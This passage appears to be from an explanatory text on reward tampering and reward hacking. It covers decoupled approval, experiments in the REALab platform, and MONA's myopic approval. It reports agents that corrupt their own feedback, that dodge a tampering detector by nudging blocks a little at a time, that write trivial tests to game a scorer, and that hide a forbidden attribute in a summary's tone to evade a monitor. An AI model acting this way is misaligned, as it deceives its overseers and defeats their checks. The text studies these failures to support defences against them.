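The values may stay inflated, for example if even the best action leads to a state with a positive offset. But they rank the actions correctly, so the action with the highest value is eventually the one with the most approval. The proof adapts the standard one for Q-learning. It uses the equal expected step sizes to show that the offset has no average effect on the difference, and the minimum rate of exploration to keep the variance bounded. It applies to finite tables, and to states that the agent keeps revisiting. So Q-learning has the stronger theoretical guarantee, but that guarantee doesn't cover the neural networks that researchers would use in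 practice.

### Why approval must be optimised myopically

Both algorithms use a discount factor of 0, so training credits each query only with its own score. One reason is that approval already includes long-term consequences, so adding up approvals would count those consequences repeatedly. Suppose the overseer gives 10 for finishing a task and 9 for a harmless delay, since the task will still get done. An agent that maximises its total approval gets 55 by delaying five times and then finishing, but only 10 by finishing at once. A myopic agent finishes at once because it compares only the immediate scores of 10 and 9.

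The other reason follows from decoupling. The agent doesn't execute the queried action unless both draws happen to be the same, so what happens next results from a different action. Adding later scores to the queried action's score would add noise but no information about that action. Crediting them to the executed action instead would bring back the incentive to tamper, because pressing a button now can raise every score from the next step onwards. The overseer therefore has to supply all the foresight, including judging where an untried action would have led.

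Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, studied this kind of myopia without the separate query. Their agent maximises the immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later, and that estimate must not depend on the action's actual consequences. They used a causal influence diagram to prove that such an agent has an instrumental control incentive on the current state, reward and approval but not on later ones, whereas an ordinary agent has incentives on all of them.

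Such an agent gains nothing by walking across the room to a button unless the overseer approves of the walk for some other reason. Once beside the button, it still gains by pressing it if the press raises its current score. Decoupling removes this incentive when the press shifts the approval for every query by the same amount.

Myopia also limits what an agent can discover. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. In their second game, AlphaGo's move 37 at first looked like a blunder to top players. Experts who scored moves in advance would probably have given it a low score, and an agent trained on their approval would have learned to avoid it.

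### Why the overseer need not recognise tampering

In the two-action case, the overseer gives the tampering action 0 because it does nothing for the task. The overseer doesn't have to know that the action corrupts the scores, and the proofs don't require $\delta$ to contain any information about $c$. Uesato and colleagues call such an overseer *tampering-agnostic*. They consider this important because a capable agent may find forms of tampering that no overseer would spot.

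Detecting and punishing tampering is more fragile than decoupled approval, which doesn't need a detector to keep the good action ahead. Suppose that under coupled feedback tampering scores 10, minus a penalty of 20 whenever a detector catches the agent. If the detector catches half of all attempts, tampering scores 0 on average, less than the good action's 1. If the agent finds a subtler method that the detector catches only 40% of the time, tampering scores 2 on average and training favours it again.

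The researchers still recommend combining the two, because decoupled approval teaches an agent to avoid tampering only if the overseer prefers other actions. If the overseer approves equally of two ways to do a task, and one of them corrupts the scores, training will not, on average, push the agent toward either. And if the overseer gives 2 points to an action called "recalibrate the scoring sensor" because it sounds useful, and 1 point to honest work, decoupled approval will teach the agent to recalibrate the sensor.

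## Experiments with decoupled approval and the cases it does not cover

The proofs for decoupled approval cover simple policies and tables of values. To test whether the method also works with neural networks, Uesato and colleagues needed a simulation in which an agent can tamper with its own feedback. Most simulators make this impossible because they pass the reward directly to the learning algorithm, so the team used REALab, a platform that Kumar and colleagues built at DeepMind to study tampering.

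### Feedback stored in movable blocks

In REALab, the agent moves through a 3D world that it sees in first person. Two blocks, the base block and the offset block, store the agent's latest score as the distance between them along one axis. At each step, the platform moves the offset block to encode a new score, and the agent then learns from whatever distance it reads. The blocks obey the same physics as everything else in the world, so the agent can push, carry or throw them.

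The platform places the offset block relative to the base block's original position, but measures the score as the offset block's distance from the base block's current position. Suppose the base block starts at position 0 and the overseer gives a score of 1, so the platform puts the offset block at 1. If the agent drags the offset block to 15, it reads a score of 15, but the platform puts the block back in its proper place when the overseer gives the next score. If the agent drags the base block to −20 instead, it reads a score of 21, and every later score is also 20 points too high.

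The main task, Unlock Door, has small apples worth 1 point each in a large room. A large apple worth 10 points lies behind a locked door, which opens when the agent stands on a sensor. Taking the large apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to collect the small ones first. The blocks play no part in the task.

Uesato and colleagues counted an episode as tampering if the score the agent read ever differed from the correct score by more than 10. Approval came from a network that had already learned the task from secure rewards, not from a person. The network rated each queried action by its estimated value minus the average over all actions, and was not designed to penalise tampering. Training took roughly 100 million steps with a query at each, so a person giving one rating per second would have needed about three years. The researchers acknowledge how much feedback this requires, but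 point to other approval-based systems that learned the Atari game Bowling and simple Minecraft levels from less than 15 minutes of human feedback.

### Results in Unlock Door

"Coupled" approval in this table means that the overseer scores the executed action:

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Mean return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary, with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
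| Q-learning, coupled approval | 26% | 9.5 |
| Q-learning, decoupled, no correction | 19% | 10.2 |
| Q-learning, decoupled | 12% | 11.9 |
| Policy gradient, coupled approval | 18% | 13.4 |
| Policy gradient, decoupled | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary, with secure rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent in the last row gets its rewards directly, so it gains nothing by moving the blocks. It still disturbs them in 6% of episodes, which is a rough estimate of how often this happens by accident. The decoupled policy gradient disturbs them at the same rate.

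Most of the improvement over ordinary reinforcement learning comes with the switch to myopic approval. The ordinary agent goes straight to the blocks and carries them around, ignoring the apples. An agent trained on coupled approval collects apples until it passes next to a block, throws or carries the block to raise its score, and then goes back to the apples. It has no reason to look for blocks, because only the immediate score counts. Decoupling removes most of the remaining tampering, cutting the rate by 12 points for the policy gradient and 14 for Q-learning.

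Each figure is an average over only two training runs. The approval agents' tampering rates differed by less than 3 points between runs, so the drops of 12 and 14 points are probably real. Returns differed by up to 1 point, so the gap between 13.4 and 13.7 could easily be chance. The tampering rates for ordinary reinforcement learning differed by 20 points, so the table doesn't show that the detector made tampering more common.

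The detector failed to prevent tampering. The researchers trained a network to recognise tampering from labelled examples, subtracted a penalty proportional to the probability of tampering it estimated, and ended the episode when that probability exceeded one half. The detector caught every episode with tampering by an ordinary agent that wasn't in its training data. But an agent trained against it learned to turn back and forth between the two blocks, moving each a little at a time, and tampered without triggering the detector in 46% of episodes. The agent learned this late in training, so anyone who had checked only the early results might have concluded that the detector worked.

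### An overseer that dislikes tampering

In a second task, Seek-Avoid, the agent collects good objects and avoids bad ones. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent tampered in 68% of episodes and had a return of 1.6. With the policy gradient, coupled and decoupled approval both had a tampering rate of 1%, with returns of 14.4 and 13.7 respectively. With Q-learning, the tampering rate was 3% for decoupled approval and 1% for coupled approval.

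In Seek-Avoid, decoupling made no visible difference to tampering, probably because Uesato and colleagues had trained the overseer, the approving network, with a penalty for tampering. That training used the true scores, which a real overseer wouldn't have access to. With an overseer that ignored tampering, agents tampered often. The Seek-Avoid result therefore supports the idea that a good enough overseer can make decoupling unnecessary, but it doesn't test decoupling itself.

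The researchers also generated 1,000 small problems at random, each with ten states and four actions. They gave every state its own offset and made the offsets larger than the rewards. An agent succeeded if its true return was more than 80% of the overseer's. The decoupled policy gradient succeeded on all 1,000 problems and the coupled one on 35%. This is strong evidence that the algorithm works as proved, but the researchers chose offsets that satisfied the proof's assumption.

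An offset can do more harm to other kinds of feedback than to approval, where a constant shift has no effect because only the differences between scores matter. In REALab, an agent can also learn by imitation, using blocks that store the demonstrator's action as a number. If the agent bumps a block and shifts the number from 3 to 5, it learns to copy the wrong action. When imitation agents had to read demonstrations from the blocks, their returns fell to between a quarter and a half of what they had been.

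### How a changing policy misleads Q-learning

The Unlock Door table shows that decoupled Q-learning tampered in 19% of episodes without its importance sampling correction and 12% with it. The correction addresses the confounding described in the previous section. In the two-action case, where tampering adds 10 points to every score, the average score was 8.2 for queries about tampering and 2.8 for queries about the good action, because most queries about tampering came from the period when the agent was tampering. The correction restored the right order, with averages of 5 for tampering and 6 for the good action.

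Uesato and colleagues simulated this two-action case and found that the agent cycles between the two actions. While the agent is mostly tampering, almost every score includes the extra 10 points, so the rare queries about the good action score about 11. The value of the good action eventually rises above that of tampering, and the agent switches to it. The extra points then disappear, and the next few queries about the good action score only 1. Its value drops, while the value of tampering stays high because the agent rarely queries it, so the agent goes back to tampering.

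They ran each version 100 times from random starting values and counted the runs in which the values favoured the good action more than 80% of the time:

| Method | Runs favouring the good action |
|---|---|
| Decoupled Q-learning with the correction | 98% |
| Decoupled Q-learning without it | 15% |
| Coupled Q-learning | 0% |
| Decoupled policy gradient | 95% |

The policy gradient's few failures came from starting values so unfavourable that the agent didn't explore enough to learn. Starting values matter even more without the correction. If the agent initially prefers the good action, it often keeps that preference under uncorrected Q-learning, whereas under coupled Q-learning it switches to tampering almost at once. Developers who can make tampering rare at the start of training may therefore get much of the benefit of decoupling even when the two draws aren't fully independent.

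The correction may work less well with a neural network, because an update for one query also changes the values of others. The researchers suggest this may be one reason decoupled Q-learning still tampered in 12% of Unlock Door episodes, twice the rate of the policy gradient.

### Tampering that favours particular actions

Uesato and colleagues consider the assumption of equal offsets too strong for many real settings. It fails for *self-aggrandizing actions*, which raise the score specifically for queries about themselves. For example, an assistant that recommends an addictive game may make its user rate game recommendations more highly without changing how the user rates anything else.

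Suppose honest help deserves a score of 1 and recommending the game deserves 0, but executing the recommendation adds 10 points to a query about the game at that step. If the agent recommends the game with probability $p$, honest help scores 1 on average and recommending the game scores $10p$. Honest help scores higher only while $p$ is below 0.1. On average, an agent that starts at 5% will learn to recommend the game less, and one that starts at 20% will learn to recommend it more. With coupled feedback, recommending the game scores 10 whatever the value of $p$.

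This fits the researchers' conjecture that decoupling can still help if the agent seldom chooses self-aggrandizing actions. They leave the proof to future work. The effect in the example also lasts only one step. If a single recommendation hooked the user for months, later queries about the game would keep scoring 10 even if the agent never recommended it again.

Decoupling helps even less when the bias is there before the agent acts. Suppose the overseer consults a copy of the model, and the copy gives 2 points too many to plans written in the model's own style. An honest plan deserves 1 and scores 1. A slick plan that would tamper with the scores deserves 0 and scores 2. If executing the slick plan also adds 10 points to every query, the scores are:

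| Executed plan | Score for the honest query | Score for the slick query |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1 | 2 |
| Slick | 11 | 12 |

The slick query leads by 1 in both rows. Decoupling cancels the 10 points but not the 2, because that error depends on the query itself and drawing the query separately doesn't remove it. When the two plans are equally likely, the average push towards the honest plan is −0.25 instead of +0.25. Freezing the copy would stop the bias from growing with further training, but the slick plan would still lead, much as the fixed judges in the maths experiments kept accepting convincing wrong answers.

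REALab couldn't test for this. The blocks can shift all later scores or change the current one but, as Kumar and colleagues note, can't permanently raise the scores of particular actions. An agent can also solve the tasks without knowing that the blocks exist. When the blocks were too far from the apples, agents never discovered tampering, so the experimenters had to adjust the distance. A personal assistant, by contrast, has to learn how its user reacts to be useful, and it can use that knowledge to manipulate them. Kumar and colleagues therefore call REALab a "valid but incomplete unit test". Failure there is reason to be very suspicious of a method, but a method that passes may still fail elsewhere.

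### Scoring actions that nobody carries out

Decoupling also makes the overseer's job harder. The overseer can watch what happens after the agent executes one action, but must score a different action whose consequences nobody sees. The network in the REALab experiments could estimate the value of any action equally easily, but a person would have to imagine where the untried action would have led.

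Asking about larger actions would make this easier, because people can judge "fetch the large apple" more readily than "turn three degrees to the left". But a large action can include many small ones, some of which may tamper with the feedback. Uesato and colleagues see this as a reason to use decoupling, since myopia alone can't prevent tampering within one action. They also suggest using amplification to help the overseer, but if the assisting copy favours the model's own style, the overseer would have the bias in the table above.

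The simulated approval was also slightly wrong in principle, because it valued each action as if the agent would act perfectly afterwards. If a shortcut runs along a ledge, a perfect walker should take it, but an agent that falls one time in five may do better to go around. The right approval depends on how well the agent currently acts, so it would have to change during training, and people may find it unnatural to give scores that way.

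The proofs also don't cover how an agent will behave in situations unlike those in training. An agent that never tampered because its developers had guarded the feedback well may still tamper once those guards are gone. Uesato and colleagues propose studying simple linear models first. The gap between observed reward and intended behaviour persists in newer systems. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) returns to AI Safety Gridworlds, an older set of small test environments, and finds that training language-model agents on the observed reward reliably raises it but fails to improve hidden safety performance, and can make it worse.

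### Myopic approval without the separate query

MONA, introduced in the previous section, keeps the myopic approval but drops the separate query. It targets *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an early action sets up a high score for a later one. Farquhar and colleagues compared it with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments. In each of the two that involve language models, they used the same scores for both methods.

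In the first experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model writes ten tests for a programming problem and then writes code that has to pass them. A fixed language model scores the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they cover. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent learned to write one trivial test ten times. Asked for a function that sorts a list, it tested only a list that was already sorted, and its code returned the input unchanged. The MONA agent used Python's sorting function. It received a lower observed reward than the ordinary agent but did much better on separate, high-quality tests.

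The result depends partly on the model that scored the tests. In the interview *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, Filan asked why a myopic agent wouldn't write trivial tests too, since they are correct and easy to write. Lindner, one of MONA's developers, replied that the scoring model probably also gave higher scores to more thorough tests, although its instructions mentioned only correctness. The team hadn't tried scoring correctness alone, and if it had, the MONA agent's behaviour might have depended on which tests it tried first. Both agents had the same scorer, so the difference between them still comes from the myopia.

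The second environment involves loan applications. The agent first writes a summary that must leave out the applicant's nationality, and a frozen model penalises any mention of it. The agent then accepts or rejects the loan on the basis of the summary alone. In the artificial data, the applicant's cash flow gives the right answer 70% of the time, while nationality gives it every time, since the bank accepts all Welsh applicants and rejects all English ones. A right decision earns 1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that ignores nationality can average at most

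$$0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times (-1) = 0.4.$$

The MONA agent scored about 0.4. The ordinary agent scored higher, which was possible only if it used nationality, yet the monitor found almost nothing to penalise. The ordinary agent had learned to hide nationality in the tone of the summary. It wrote that a Welsh teacher with an income just above her expenses had a "very low debt-to-income ratio", but that an otherwise identical English teacher's margin was extremely low and needed careful consideration. When the researchers swapped only the nationalities, the ordinary agent's score fell sharply, while the MONA agent's stayed about the same. The monitor apparently had little effect, because the ordinary agent still hid nationality when the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of it.

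The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent should push one box into the hole, and a camera ends the episode when it detects this. An agent that first blocks the camera with a box can push in both and collect two rewards. Here, the MONA agent's approval came from the value of the intended behaviour. Ordinary training blocked the camera in 91.5% of episodes, while MONA never did and behaved as intended in 99.9%. MONA also corrected an agent that initially always blocked the camera, so it can remove this behaviour as well as keep agents from discovering it.

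When the researchers made the approval less accurate, fully myopic agents failed at the task more often. Letting the agents plan a few steps ahead restored their performance, but when they planned too far ahead, they used the camera trick again. Farquhar and colleagues also proved that a MONA agent does at least as well as an expert if the approval for each action equals the value of taking it and then letting the expert finish the task. Unlike an imitator, which can only repeat what the expert does, the agent can choose the best next action given how the expert would continue.

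MONA doesn't prevent hacks that need only one step. In the programming task, an agent can write sensible tests and then code that lists the expected answers. This sometimes happened, and the researchers discouraged it with a penalty for long code. Filan also raised an objection from a 2020 essay by Richard Ngo, that an overseer's imagination can be gamed. Suppose an AI writes the opening of a book, and the overseer imagines that the finished book will sell well, without noticing that it will be propaganda for AI. Approving the opening then rewards a harmful long-term plan, even though training optimizes only one step ahead.

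### Where the approval comes from

MONA also depends on the approval not reflecting the actual outcome of the agent's action. In another version of the loan task, a frozen model read the agent's summary and made the decision, and the result became the approval for the summary. Farquhar and colleagues describe this as related to decoupled approval, because the agent can no longer coordinate with its later self. But the agent learned to coordinate with the frozen model instead, conveying nationality through the tone of the summary. The frozen model responded to the tone without being trained to.

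Freezing the second decision-maker therefore didn't prevent a two-step hack. The ordinary agent's early summaries also swayed a frozen model, so the agent had at first relied on the same weakness. Later in training, it developed a code that it could read better than the frozen model could.

The researchers rank six ways of producing approval, roughly from safest to least safe:

| How the overseer arrives at a score | Main drawback |
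|---|---|
| Predicts whether the action would help if the overseer finished the task | Rejects plans the overseer couldn't carry out |
| Predicts how useful the action will be to the agent | Rejects plans the overseer doesn't understand |
| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | The predictor may foresee a high score without revealing that it comes from a hack |
| Finishes the task in a simulation and looks at the result | The agent can nudge the overseer into completing a hack |
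| Lets the agent finish the task in a simulation | Rewards any hack that works in the simulation |
| Lets the agent finish the task in reality | Is the same as ordinary reinforcement learning |

The frozen-model version belongs in the fourth row, with the model in the overseer's place. The main language-model experiments used the method in the second row. Farquhar and colleagues left it to others to find out which method best balances safety and performance.

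*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) began to address this by replacing the ideal approval with a learned one. One small classifier estimates the probability that an action belongs to the intended behaviour, another estimates the probability that it belongs to the camera trick, and the approval is the first probability minus the second. In the best run, the agent never blocked the camera but completed the task as intended only 11.9% of the time.

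This doesn't yet show that learned approval is safe. An agent that usually fails to push one box into the hole has little chance of blocking the camera and pushing in two. The run lasted 1,536 steps, enough for about 30 full-length episodes, whereas the original experiments used about a million. Most settings also had only one run. Heath gives the same warnings and says longer training could either lead to competent behaviour or bring back the trick.

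### The five routes again

Decoupled approval and MONA both treat the score as a plain number, which closes the gradient path, but the weight path stays open if the overseer consults the current model. Decoupling removes the incentive to use the action path when tampering affects all queries equally, and MONA removes it when the benefit of tampering comes only at a later step. The decoupled algorithms cover both cases by including their own form of myopic approval, but an action that raises only its own score can still benefit from tampering. Both methods leave the output path open because the overseer has to read or imagine the action it scores.

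Developers can also undo the protection by keeping whichever checkpoint has the highest observed score. In the two-action case, an agent that tampers with probability $p$ has an average observed score of $(1-p) + 10p$. An agent that tampers 90% of the time scores 9.1 and one that tampers 10% of the time scores 1.9, although their true approval is 0.1 and 0.9 respectively. Decoupled training would push both agents towards the good action, but the developer would keep the one that tampers more.
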